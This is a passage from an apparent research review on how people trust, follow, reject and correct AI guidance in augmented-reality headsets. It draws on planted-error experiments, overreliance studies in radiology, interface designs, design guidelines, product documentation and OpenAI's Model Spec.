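Some of these additional mistakes may have resulted from the first ones, since putting the wrong liquid in a vessel can spoil later steps. But the same people also did worse in the second task (88.9% against 96.0%) and the third (77.0% against 87.5%), when the assistant made no errors. They may have been less careful or less comfortable with the machine from the start, which would partly explain both why they followed the wrong instructions and why they made more mistakes.

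### Trust and early errors

Rejc measured trust by asking participants to rate six statements about the AI from 1 to 5, for example that it was reliable and worked quickly. People who trusted the AI more after the first task had also followed more of its errors. The correlation was .59, and in a simple statistical model each extra point of trust was associated with about 2.2 times as many followed errors. The link was no longer statistically significant when the model also included workload and experience with AI and AR.

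The thesis interprets this as a sign that trusting users are more likely to follow wrong guidance. But participants gave these ratings after encountering the errors, so noticing the errors could instead have lowered their trust. The ratings from before the first task somewhat support this second explanation.

| Average trust (1 to 5) | Before the tasks | After task 1 (three errors) | After task 2 (no errors) | After task 3 (no errors) |
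|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed at least one error | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Followed no errors | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

The two groups started with similar trust. It then fell by 0.81 points among people who followed none of the wrong instructions and by 0.22 among those who followed some. The difference between these falls was not statistically significant. The questionnaire was also less consistent before the tasks than after them, so a real difference at the start could have gone undetected. The pattern still makes sense, because a technician who opens the wrong valve without realising it has no reason to trust the glasses less.

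Trust did not recover in either group, even though the assistant made no mistakes in the next two tasks. A few early mistakes could therefore make users doubt good guidance for some time. This experiment can't show whether early errors do more damage than late ones, because no participants saw the errors in the last task instead of the first. Practice on the machine could also have affected the later ratings.

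Rejc also compared these participants with 18 people who had used the same system without planted errors in an earlier study. After the first task, average trust was significantly lower with the errors (2.63) than without them (3.51). However, the group that saw errors had also started with lower trust, at 3.08 compared with 3.48. Subtracting that initial difference reduces the gap from 0.88 points to 0.48, so the errors probably lowered trust, but by less than 0.88 points.

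General scepticism about AI may not protect people either. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), a study of prompts that ask AR users to reflect on their task, all 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of content from language models such as ChatGPT, but did not express similar doubts about the AR instructions. Participants described the overlays as part of the physical task, and the interface did not show where the instructions came from. In Rejc's experiment, a separate questionnaire about trust in language models did not predict how many wrong instructions people followed. This is weak evidence because answers to the questionnaire were not very consistent.

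### Looking at the manual

The correct instruction was available in the headset's manual throughout. Rejc used the headset's eye tracking to test whether people who looked at the manual more followed fewer errors, and found no such link. In the first task, the number of errors followed had a correlation of −.10 with time spent looking at the manual and −.13 with time spent looking at the assistant's chat window. Neither correlation was close to significant.

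People who followed errors looked at the manual for slightly longer on average, 333 seconds compared with 289. A person may look at a page to compare it with the assistant's answer or because they are lost, and eye tracking can't distinguish the two. Rejc's scoring also allowed for people who checked the manual and then followed the wrong instruction anyway. A designer who counts glances at a manual as checks would therefore probably overestimate how much people check.

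Across all three tasks, people with higher trust looked more at the chat window and less at the manual, which the thesis interprets as reduced checking. That analysis treats three measurements from each person as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. When Rejc analysed the tasks separately, only the link between trust and looking at the chat window in the third task was significant. By then the assistant was making no errors, so spending more time on its instructions could have been sensible.

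Workload did not explain who followed wrong instructions either. Participants who followed none rated the first task about as demanding as those who followed some (8.1 and 8.5 on a scale of 1 to 20). With 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the idea that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they are overloaded.

### Errors that nobody planted

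Planting errors lets researchers count exactly how many wrong instructions participants could have followed, but planted errors may not resemble a real assistant's mistakes. Two studies with blind or partially sighted users suggest how often real mistakes occur. One of them, *AROMA* (2025), describes a cooking assistant that answers questions about a recipe video and the user's own kitchen. On average, 67% of its answers were factually accurate. Rejc's assistant was wrong on 19% of the substeps, which is not unrealistically high by that standard.

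AROMA also sometimes misidentified the kind of question a participant had asked, a less dramatic failure than naming the wrong pump. One participant who asked about a step expected to hear how to do it and how long it would take, but was told only what the step was. Such an answer contains too little information for a user to usefully reject, so they can only ask again.

In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people used AI-rewritten manuals to assemble and operate household products. They completed fewer than half of the steps correctly without human help. This score is strict because every step after an error counted as wrong, so someone whose only mistake was on step 8 of 16 would score 44%. Some errors had nothing to do with AI, such as steps people skipped because advertisements popped up in the online manual.

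Neither study's accuracy figure separates the wrong answers that people followed from those they rejected. The users also had fewer ways to check an instruction than a sighted technician, who can compare it with the pump at a glance. These studies are therefore better evidence of how often guidance fails than of how well people catch the failures.

### Two guides that disagree

When an assistant is wrong and the manual is right, the user has two conflicting instructions. De Souza Cardoso, Schwandt and colleagues (2026) created such a conflict in *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*. Their 21 participants wore a Meta Quest 3 headset and had three minutes to switch off a beeping, flashing device with coloured cables. Two virtual people gave instructions and disagreed at three points, for example about whether to remove the red or the yellow cable. Both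 sets of instructions worked, so participants could not make a mistake by choosing one guide over the other.

The team could analyse 19 recordings, which contained 57 disagreements between the guides. In 65% of these, participants followed the instruction they heard first. Many also switched between the guides or tried to satisfy both. When the guides named different cables, eight people removed both cables. Participants rated the two guides about equally trustworthy, so they had little basis for choosing between them except the order of the instructions.

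This suggests that a correct manual is at a disadvantage when spoken instructions are wrong. Users hear the instructions automatically but have to read the manual to discover the conflict, and a hurried user may already have acted by then. This disadvantage would probably matter less in Rejc's experiment, where participants asked for each instruction and no alarm was beeping. Following both guides is also a poor strategy on a real machine, where switching on two pumps because the instructions conflict could be worse than following either one.

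### Experience and wrong advice

None of Rejc's participants had used the Juice Mixer before, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have caught the errors. The clearest evidence on expertise comes from a judgement task without AR or any physical procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

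The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. It shows the accuracy each group would have on the 40 later mammograms, 70% of which had correct suggestions.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

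Radiologists in the three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have missed the effect of experience. The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when the AI was wrong, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. By this calculation, only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. The other groups lost more accuracy by departing from correct suggestions than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier formula for the pump technician, so moderate experience isn't necessarily enough for rejecting suggestions to improve accuracy.

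Sánchez warns against applying these figures directly to clinics, because the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. It is even less certain that the figures apply to physical work. An experienced technician can feel that a thread is seized or hear that the wrong pump has started, while the radiologists had only the image. But a technician with twenty years' experience of other pumps may not know how the switches on this one are numbered.

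General training about AI doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without deliberate errors. The trial had no group without the course, so it doesn't show whether the course helped somewhat. In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some overreliance on AR guidance may therefore be the ordinary habit of following advice from a source that seems competent.

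Experts can also miss what the AI leaves out. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The AR equivalent would be an assistant that leaves out a safety check. All three errors in Rejc's experiment were instructions to do something wrong, so it did not test the effect of omissions.

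### Estimating rejection rates from planted errors

An experiment with planted errors gives a reasonable estimate of $h$, the chance that a user rejects a wrong suggestion. Rejc's participants did not follow 33 of the 54 wrong instructions, so $h$ was at most about 0.61.

The true figure may be lower, because people can fail to follow an instruction without rejecting it. The assistant answered only when asked, so anyone who read a step in the manual instead would have avoided the error without hearing it. Someone might also have misheard the instruction and done the right thing by accident. Rejc acknowledges that people who followed none of the wrong instructions had not necessarily noticed the errors.

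The experiment did not count how often people rejected correct instructions, but its results set a rough upper limit on the harm from doing so. The assistant gave correct guidance for 13 of the 16 substeps in the first task, or 234 substeps across all 18 people. Assuming that everyone who avoided a wrong instruction then did that substep correctly, people got about 17% of these 234 substeps wrong. The 17% also includes ordinary slips and the consequences of earlier mistakes. Mistaken rejections may explain very little of it, because people also got 8% of the substeps wrong in the second task and 19% in the third, where the assistant was always right.

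Participants completed 79% of the substeps in the first task correctly. Following the assistant's instructions exactly would have given 81%, and following the manual would have given 100%. Although participants had the correct instructions in view, their average accuracy was no higher than the faulty assistant's.

An AR experiment could count rejections of both wrong and correct instructions, as Xu, Dahmani and colleagues did with text questions. It could do this by recording which instructions each person heard, what they did next, and why. The reasons would distinguish a person who caught the error ("the manual has pump 4") from one who pressed the wrong switch by accident.

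These rates would still depend on the conditions. Rejc's participants always had a correct manual beside them, so anyone who doubted the assistant could easily find the right step. A technician without a manual might catch the same error but have to guess the correct step. The participants were also new to the machine and risked only spilling coloured water, whereas someone working on a pressurised pump may check more carefully.

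Error frequency is harder to make realistic. If an assistant is wrong once in 100 instructions, a participant must receive 300 instructions to encounter three errors on average. Rejc's sessions lasted up to 90 minutes and covered 50 substeps, so at that pace each person would need about six sessions. To save time, researchers usually plant errors far more often, which gives participants more reason to become suspicious than users of a more accurate product would have.

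## Experiments on interfaces for checking, rejecting and correcting suggestions

To reject a wrong instruction, a technician has to suspect it, report it through the glasses, and get back to useful guidance. Designers have tried to make each step easier, but their experiments mostly measured effort, understanding or satisfaction. An interface can score well on all three while its users still follow an arrow to the wrong valve. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, did count how often people rejected wrong advice, but their participants answered questions on a screen rather than doing physical work.

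### Saying no with both hands full

A technician who is holding the filter housing can't easily press a button. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an AR assistant from Google that offers help in everyday situations, such as reading a menu or exercising at a gym, and accepts several kinds of reply. The table lists the ways a user can decline an offer and a likely difficulty with each at the pump.

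| Method | How the user says no | Protection against accidents | Likely difficulty at the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Says "no" or hums "mm-mm" | The system ignores words it recognises with less than 70% confidence | Motor noise |
| Head | Shakes their head | The head must change direction three or four times | Looking back and forth between two valves |
| Hand | Gives a thumbs-down | The user must hold the gesture for one second | Gloves, or hands full of parts |
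| Gaze | Looks at the "no" button | The user must look for 3.5 seconds | Reading the panel can select an answer |

The assistant turns off methods that are unlikely to work, such as voice in a noisy place. Ten Google employees compared it with an ordinary voice assistant and rated the workload at about 21 out of 100 with the new assistant and 43 with the voice assistant. But each interaction took longer with the new assistant (28.5 seconds compared with 16.4).

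With the voice assistant, participants asked for what they wanted, while the new assistant first made an offer that they had to read and answer, so the extra 12 seconds is not just the time it takes to shake one's head. The new assistant's lower workload may likewise come from participants not having to think of a request. The study provides little evidence about rejecting a wrong step, because Lee and colleagues chose everyday situations without a sequence of instructions and didn't plant bad suggestions.

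Participants did run into some practical problems. Six switched to voice or head gestures when they were holding something, such as a dumbbell. Five found that gaze selection interfered with reading and deliberately looked away to avoid selecting something by accident. Three wanted a sign that the assistant had registered their reply. Without one, a technician who shakes their head and still sees the arrow can't tell whether the glasses missed the gesture or are repeating the advice.

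The signals in a reply can also conflict, for example when someone nods while saying "no". Lee and colleagues suggest giving more weight to whichever signal is more reliable in the situation, but they had not built this. For a safety warning, it would probably be better to treat conflicting signals as no answer and ask again.

The easiest way to reply to a suggestion is to carry on working. In a workshop that Lee and colleagues held before building the assistant, three of the 12 participants proposed ways to make the reply part of the activity, such as continuing a task to mean yes. In step-by-step guidance, carrying on could instead mean no. If "Release the pressure" appears and the technician unscrews the housing next, they may have rejected the instruction, missed it, or already released the pressure.

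Software that learns from this kind of behaviour can misread it. In *Addressing attentional issues in augmented reality with adaptive agents*, Syiem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked people to solve a murder mystery using clues on 60 virtual notes. An AI agent outlined the notes it classified as relevant and folded others down to a heading, which users could undo. The agent counted opening a folded note or ignoring an outlined one as negative feedback.

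The agent scored 0.93 with a simulated user, while random choices scored 0.12. But it didn't significantly improve performance in an experiment where 60 people used paper notes, AR alone or AR with the agent. Results also varied more among people using the agent than among those using AR alone. Whether people accepted its recommendations depended partly on whether they trusted it, liked how it arranged notes and knew what it could do, none of which applied to the simulated user. A real user might ignore a useful note because they dislike the agent's highlighting, and the agent would then wrongly learn that the note was irrelevant. AR glasses should therefore treat carrying on as weak evidence of rejection and leave the step open until they have stronger evidence.

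### When to make a suggestion

Li and colleagues designed Satori, a proactive assistant, to display each instruction just as the user finishes the previous step. It runs two processes at once to do this.

One of Satori's processes uses a language model to predict the next action from recent camera frames, the user's goal, the plan for the task and the objects in view. The other detects when the user completes checkpoints, the small parts that make up the current step. Once the user has completed them all, Satori displays the stored prediction. An earlier version made its prediction only after the user had finished, so the user typically waited about three seconds. To reduce false detections, a fast local model checks the camera images first, then a slower, more accurate model checks its result.

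Satori asks the user to confirm its guess at the overall goal, as well as the completion of each step. In early tests it identified the goal correctly 85% of the time, so it doesn't start guiding a task until the user accepts the guess. The user can answer either question with a pinch or by voice.

Li and colleagues write that asking about the goal ensures "error-free task launching", but this is true only if users read the question. If they caught half of the wrong guesses, Satori would still start the wrong guide 7.5% of the time. Most people repairing a pump would notice if their glasses offered to help them make coffee, but they would be less likely to notice if the guide was for a similar pump. Users also have to reply at every step, which may encourage them to say yes without looking.

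Li and colleagues tested Satori with 16 people who arranged flowers, connected a game console, cleaned a room and made coffee. The comparison system used guidance from six professional AR designers, and a hidden experimenter triggered each instruction at the right moment. Participants rated the two systems' guidance about equally for timing, usefulness and ease of understanding. That is a good result for Satori, since the experimenter could see what the user was doing. However, a study of 16 people could have missed a moderate difference.

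It also didn't test whether good timing helps people reject wrong steps. Good timing could even make this harder, because the instruction arrives before the user has thought about what to do next. Srinivasan and Thomason avoided this problem by having people answer each question before seeing the AI's advice. A technician could do the same by naming the next step aloud, but few would tolerate doing this throughout a repair.

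### Questions and pauses

Another approach is to ask users questions about the task as they work. *From Following to Understanding* tested short questions that appeared below AR instructions. The researchers based the questions on studies of reflection in education and refined them with nine people. The questions they kept were about whether a step is necessary, how it affects the result, or what would happen if something changed. For the pump, one question might be "What would happen if you unscrewed the housing now?"

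The nine people were much less keen on prompts that told them to stop and reflect, which one called "a bit bossy". In the final version, a question appeared three seconds after the instruction, and users could ignore it.

Sixteen beginners then made coffee and built an electronic circuit while wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset. Each person had questions in one task and plain instructions in the other. With the questions, their scores on a later quiz were 0.66 standard deviations higher. They also opened 54% of the extra explanations available at the steps with questions, compared with 32% at the same steps without them. Apparently 15 of 16 tasks succeeded with questions and 11 of 16 without, but this difference was not statistically significant. (The paper gives the higher rate as 94.8%, which doesn't match any whole number out of 16.)

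In the circuit task, people who had the questions rated their understanding at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 without them. How well people thought they understood a task was also unrelated to their quiz scores. The questions may have made some people aware of gaps in their knowledge, which could lead them to check an instruction or to depend on it more.

The experiment included no wrong instructions, so it can't show which happened. Trust in the instructions averaged 4.94 out of 5 for coffee and 4.5 for circuits, and two participants said they had never doubted them until the task failed. A technician who knows why the pressure must be released is probably better at finding another way to release it. In the earlier formula, that would raise $s_w$, the chance of finding the right alternative, but it wouldn't necessarily raise $h$, the chance of noticing that the instruction is wrong.

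Cognitive forcing is a stronger method because the interface makes people do something that takes effort, or wait, before they can accept advice. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think*, found that this can reduce overreliance. Srinivasan and Thomason built on it by testing a ten-second wait, which they used only when people said they trusted the AI highly. Participants saw the advice but couldn't give a final answer until the ten seconds were up. With the wait, they followed less wrong advice and gave more correct answers.

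Delaying the advice itself did not noticeably improve people's decisions. When people had little trust in the AI, Srinivasan and Thomason displayed the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before its answer, although the AI was doing no extra processing. The two delays were for people with different levels of trust, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a pause is plausibly more useful when the user already has something to check.

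A ten-second pause at every step would add 80 seconds to the eight-step filter job, and technicians would soon resent it. Pausing only before unscrewing the housing and reopening the valve would add 20 seconds. *From Following to Understanding* suggests that designers consider questions users can't dismiss when safety is a task's main concern. That seems reasonable before a dangerous step, as long as the user can always stop work.

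### Showing evidence and uncertainty

Time to think helps little if the technician has nothing to check the suggestion against. An arrow with the words "Close this valve" shows only the system's conclusion. The glasses could also show the label that the camera read or a photograph from the manual. The reference picture in Warden and colleagues' experiment similarly helped people reject wrong objects.

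An interface could show what the AI has inferred about the job. Satori displays the current goal, the object the user needs and a tick for each completed checkpoint. If a tick appears beside "pressure released" too soon, a technician can see where the mistake came from. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the ticks helped people notice errors, and the ticks might also make a wrong conclusion look more convincing.

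A confidence score is another option, but it needs to be calibrated, meaning that advice with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason compared a calibrated assistant with an overconfident one. For both, they chose the displayed confidence $c$ at random between 50% and 95%. The calibrated assistant was right with probability $c$. For the overconfident assistant, they drew the true probability from a triangular distribution between 50% and $c$, with values near $c$ the most likely. Its average is

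$$\frac{0.5 + 2c}{3}$$

When this assistant displayed 95% confidence, it was therefore right only about 80% of the time. A user who took the number literally would see about one error in five suggestions instead of the expected one in 20. Across all values of $c$, the displayed confidence would average 72.5%, while the assistant was right 65% of the time.

A single confidence percentage in AR guidance can also hide which facts are uncertain. The glasses may identify the filter housing with 95% confidence but have no data on whether it is under pressure. A message such as "Pressure unknown, check the gauge" would be more useful than a score that combines the two. Designers would need to test such messages with both correct and wrong instructions, because a message that makes people doubt everything would also lead them to reject correct instructions.

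### A visible plan and a way back

People also need help after departing from the instructions. Before building RegulAR, Ye and colleagues watched six people work with fixed AR instructions and an AI assistant that answered questions. Even when participants knew the next step, they often stopped to work out whether what they had done was right and whether they could go on.

When RegulAR detects an error, it highlights the affected part of the task graph described earlier and explains what happened, why it matters and how to recover. If the user has skipped something, it points to the earliest missing step. During the egg task, one user added cocoa powder, which the researchers had put out as a misleading alternative to pepper. RegulAR explained the problem and told the user to start again from cracking the eggs. The assistant without a graph said that something was wrong but not how to fix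 it.

The graph also reduced false warnings. The table uses Ye and colleagues' counts from 12 people, who each did one task with each system. The shares of false warnings are calculated from the published detection rates and the number of false alarms.

| Type of error | RegulAR: errors found | RegulAR: false warnings | No graph: errors found | No graph: false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | 16 of 21 | 24% | 12 of 18 | 79% |
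| Failed action | 5 of 7 | 17% | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Different method | 47 of 59 | 18% | 20 of 30 | 43% |
| Extra action | 20 of 22 | 33% | 16 of 16 | 52% |

A user who dismissed every warning about a skipped step would have been right about four times out of five with the assistant that had no graph, but only about one time in four with RegulAR. Users who switch to a better system may therefore need to unlearn the habit of dismissing warnings. The figures make both systems look somewhat better than they were, because Ye and colleagues didn't score error detection when the system had misidentified the action. There were also too few failed actions for a reliable comparison.

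Participants rated their understanding of the task's structure at 6.0 out of 7 with RegulAR and 4.25 without the graph. They rated their understanding of the consequences of an error at 6.25 and 3.9, respectively. Ten of the 12 said they would choose RegulAR for future tasks, although two found the graph distracting. Workload didn't differ significantly.

Most of these results concern how supported people felt. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this is stronger than their evidence for actual recovery, and they recommend measuring how long recovery takes and how many errors remain. Participants also left decisions to the assistant, particularly when they were unsure, so better recovery support could increase overreliance.

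The plan itself may also be wrong. In a check of ten graphs that RegulAR generated from written instructions, an average of 3.3% of the links between steps and 5.2% of the actions contained errors. RegulAR doesn't reopen a completed action unless a later error invalidates it. This stops the display from jumping back and forth, but it could leave the pressure wrongly recorded as off. The technician should be able to override that rule with a correction.

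### Adapting to the user's trust

The methods above mostly treat all users alike, but someone who trusts the glasses too much needs different help from someone who ignores them. Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an assistant could adapt to how much each user trusted it. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. After learning which answer was correct, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

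Trust affected both kinds of mistake. When the doctors disagreed with the AI at first, they then accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but the last one used a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and had 30 people in each group. These are the results for science questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

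| Outcome | Same advice for everyone | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Gave the correct final answer when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is much better evidence about rejection than a satisfaction rating. The adaptation reduced the problem, but people with high trust still followed more than two in five wrong answers. In the simulated experiments, giving the same explanations all the time generally helped less than giving them only when trust was low or high. Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because those who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

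This method would be hard to use in an AR system. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem and reported their trust each time, but a technician may not find out for weeks that a seal was badly fitted. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions, using measures such as how often the AI had recently been right. None of their methods had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either high or low trust. If AR glasses misjudged a sceptical technician's trust, they could give the technician more reasons to doubt a correct warning.

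High trust is also reasonable when the AI is far more accurate than the user. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with how well the AI performs. A company could do this only if it knew how often its guidance was wrong for each kind of step.

### A rejection from start to finish

No experiment has combined all these methods, but the filter job shows how they could work together. Suppose the glasses display "Release the pressure" with an arrow pointing to a red button on the housing, and the technician shakes their head.

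The glasses first fade the arrow and display "Step declined", so the technician knows the gesture worked. They then check the recent video for the reason the technician declined, because the reason determines what the system should change. If the video shows the technician pressing the button a minute ago, the likely reason is that the step is already done. Otherwise the glasses ask one short multiple-choice question, which the technician can answer with a word or a tilt of the head.

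| Technician's reason | Change to the system's record | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| "Already done" | Marks the step as reported by the technician but not confirmed by the camera | Unscrewing the housing becomes available |
| "Wrong part" | Keeps the step open and discards the AI's identification of the button | The technician points to the right part |
| "Can't do it here" | Keeps the pressure marked as unreleased | The glasses look for another method, such as opening a tap further along the pipe, or advise stopping |
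| "Different job" | Suspends the plan | The technician states the new goal |
| No answer | Keeps the step open without assuming a reason | The message stays hidden unless the technician reaches for the housing |

The system should record the rejection as "declined" rather than "error", since the technician may be right. The rejection should also affect only this job at first, because one rejection isn't enough evidence to change the instructions for everyone who owns the pump.

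The designer then has to decide whether the glasses should repeat the warning. If the technician from the earlier calculation works with an AI that is right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 suggestions the technician's rejections rescue 40 steps that the AI got wrong and spoil 18 that it got right. Suppose the glasses repeated every rejected instruction and the technician then followed half of them, regardless of which were right. This would prevent 9 spoiled steps but undo 20 rescues. Repeating every instruction would therefore do more harm than good unless spoiling a correct step was more than about 2.2 times as bad as following a wrong one.

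The suggestion to release the pressure easily passes this test, because pressing the button unnecessarily takes a second, while unscrewing a pressurised housing could injure someone. A suggestion to use a particular make of sealing ring would usually fail, so the glasses should accept the technician's choice without further prompts.

RegulAR's impact score, described earlier, shows how a system can get this decision wrong. For each action $a$, it multiplies the risk of an error by the action's structural importance:

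$$\phi(a) = 0.5\,\frac{D(a)}{D_{\max}} + 0.5\,\frac{L(a)}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $D(a)$ is the number of later actions that depend on $a$, and $L(a)$ is the longest remaining path to the end of the task. Each is divided by its largest value in the task. If we treat the filter job as a single chain of eight actions, releasing the pressure is the third. Its importance is $0.5 \times 5/7 + 0.5 \times 6/8$, or about 0.73. With a risk of 0.9, skipping it scores 0.66.

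Screwing the housing back on is the seventh action, with an importance of only about 0.20. With the same risk of 0.9, skipping it scores 0.18, although opening the valve on a loose housing could flood the room. The formula is sensible for estimating how much an error will disrupt the rest of a recipe, but it underrates dangers near the end of a job. The decision to warn again should depend on how serious the harm is and whether anyone can undo it.

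In this case, the technician says "already done" and reaches for the housing. The glasses repeat the warning once, with a reason and a quick check: "I can't see the pressure. Press the red button again before unscrewing." If no water or air escapes when the technician presses it, the step was probably already done, and the glasses can move on to the housing.

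## What design guidelines, product documents and laws say about rejection

Most makers of AR guidance can decide whether to let users decline a step, as the technician did with the pressure button. Design guidelines recommend making this easy, and some companies publish rules for how their products or AI models should respond when a user does. European law will require that a person be able to override certain high-risk AI systems. These documents show what companies promise or must provide, but they don't show what people do while wearing the glasses.

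### Microsoft's design guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from research, industry and the press into 18 guidelines for products that use AI. The table lists those most relevant to rejection, with an example of each at the pump.

| Guideline | What the user should be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support efficient dismissal | Easily dismiss or ignore unwanted help | Clear the arrow and carry on working |
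| Support efficient correction | Easily edit, refine or recover when the AI is wrong | Tell the glasses that the arrow is on the outlet valve |
| Provide global controls | Customise what the AI monitors and how it behaves | Turn off unrequested suggestions |

Dismissal and correction were originally part of a single guideline. The team separated them so that designers could check each one on its own.

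Several people who tested an early draft also confused correcting one error with changing a setting, so the team added the word "global" to the guideline on settings. Some products may not separate the two, for example if users can only remove one wrong arrow by switching off all arrows.

To test the guidelines, 49 design practitioners looked for examples in 20 popular products, such as email services, navigation apps and voice assistants. They found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it broke one. The guidelines broken most often relative to how often they were followed included providing global controls, explaining why the system did something, and making clear how often it may be wrong. The last two would help a technician decide whether to reject a step. The counts aren't failure rates, because they depend on what the practitioners happened to notice, and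 the products have probably changed a good deal since 2019.

None of the 20 products was an AR guidance system, and some of the good examples would be hard to copy in one. A practitioner praised an online shop for placing its recommendations low on the page, where they were easy to scroll past. The technician can't scroll past an arrow on a valve, and designers anchor it there so that people will notice it. An example of good correction was a voice assistant that displayed "Tap to Edit" under a reminder, but tapping requires a free hand. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that products without a graphical interface and high-risk areas such as robot-assisted surgery may need additional guidelines.

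The guidelines also cover only what a reviewer can see by inspecting the interface. A reviewer can quickly find the dismiss button but may not discover that the same wrong suggestion returns an hour later. For the same reason, the team left out a principle from a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz that a system should infer the ideal action from the costs, benefits and uncertainties. That judgement determines whether the glasses should repeat a warning after the user has declined it. A product could therefore follow all 18 guidelines and still keep showing the technician reminders about the make of a sealing ring while dropping the warning about pressure.

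The guidelines also don't settle whether "the user" who gets the global controls should be a technician or their employer's administrator. People who use a music app usually choose its settings themselves, but an employer may configure the technician's glasses.

### What product documents provide

Microsoft's AR work-instruction product, Dynamics 365 Guides, displays steps on the HoloLens 2, a headset the company has stopped making. According to its documentation, users with the author role write the steps and place the 3D cues, while operators can follow a guide but not edit it. Operators can go forward and back or use an outline to jump to another step. A technician whose pump has no tank could therefore skip "drain the tank" without confirming that they had done it.

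But skipping the step doesn't correct the instruction, so the next technician will see the same one unless someone tells the author. Microsoft also offers analytics reports on how long technicians spend on each step. If ten technicians spend two seconds on a step that should take two minutes, the author has good reason to check the instruction. If only one does, a manager might wrongly conclude that the technician is careless.

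Meta's AI glasses work differently because no author approves the answers in advance. A model generates each reply from the wearer's question and sometimes a camera image. The wearer can easily reject a reply by ignoring it, asking again or turning off the "Hey Meta" voice control. But in April 2025 Meta told owners that it would store their voice recordings by default, and that they could delete recordings but no longer opt out of storage. Meta may therefore keep a spoken rejection such as "no, that's the wrong valve", although its documents do not describe the glasses as a tool for monitoring workers.

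Augmedics' xvision surgical system uses a headset to display a patient's spine, reconstructed from scans, over the surgeon's view of the body. It shows where the instruments are relative to the spine rather than a sequence of steps, so a surgeon who rejects its guidance is rejecting a displayed position. The US regulator's clearance conditions state that surgeons should not rely on the 3D view alone for exact positions and should always use it together with the two-dimensional scan images that the headset also displays.

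The scan images are a stronger safeguard than a dismiss button because they give the surgeon something to check the overlay against. But both views depend on the same tracking, so if the system misaligns the scans with the patient's body, the two could agree and both be wrong. To catch that error, the surgeon would need an independent check, such as touching a known point on the bone with an instrument or taking an X-ray.

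The surgeon normally also has the authority to act on a doubt. A factory operator may not have that authority, since an employer can require every step even if the software lets people skip some. Product documents describe what the buttons do, so they can't show whether a worker is allowed to press them.

### How OpenAI wants its models to treat a refusal

Many AR assistants use a general-purpose language model that its developer has already trained to respond to disagreement in a certain way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says that if a user seems to be heading away from their own long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may push back but leaves the final decision to the person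 in charge.

A system can respect a user's decision without agreeing with the reason for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model replies that the scientific consensus is otherwise and that it isn't there to persuade the user, then drops the subject. Under a separate rule against sycophancy, the model should not change its position on a factual question just to agree with the user.

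In the pump example, these rules would let the technician go ahead without the glasses recording the pressure as released. The model's estimate of the pressure would change only if there were new evidence. An interface with a single "OK" button can't distinguish a decision to go ahead from confirmation that the pressure has been released.

OpenAI also wants the model to raise some concerns before it helps. In another example, a user who has been saving for a home asks for a resignation letter because they plan to quit the next day. OpenAI's preferred response first points out that quitting conflicts with saving for a home and suggests alternatives. OpenAI classes writing the letter straight away as a violation. The short delay, which does little harm to someone who wants a letter, could do more harm to a technician who is holding a leaking joint and has asked for the next step.

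Some of the guidance on uncertainty transfers more easily to AR. If a user sends a blurred photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pills are for, the model should ask for the name on the label instead of guessing. The equivalent at the pump would be "I can't read the valve label. What does it say?" OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. By default, models should use ordinary words rather than percentages. Users can take in words faster than a confidence score, but it is harder to check whether claims qualified with "I think" are right as often as they should be.

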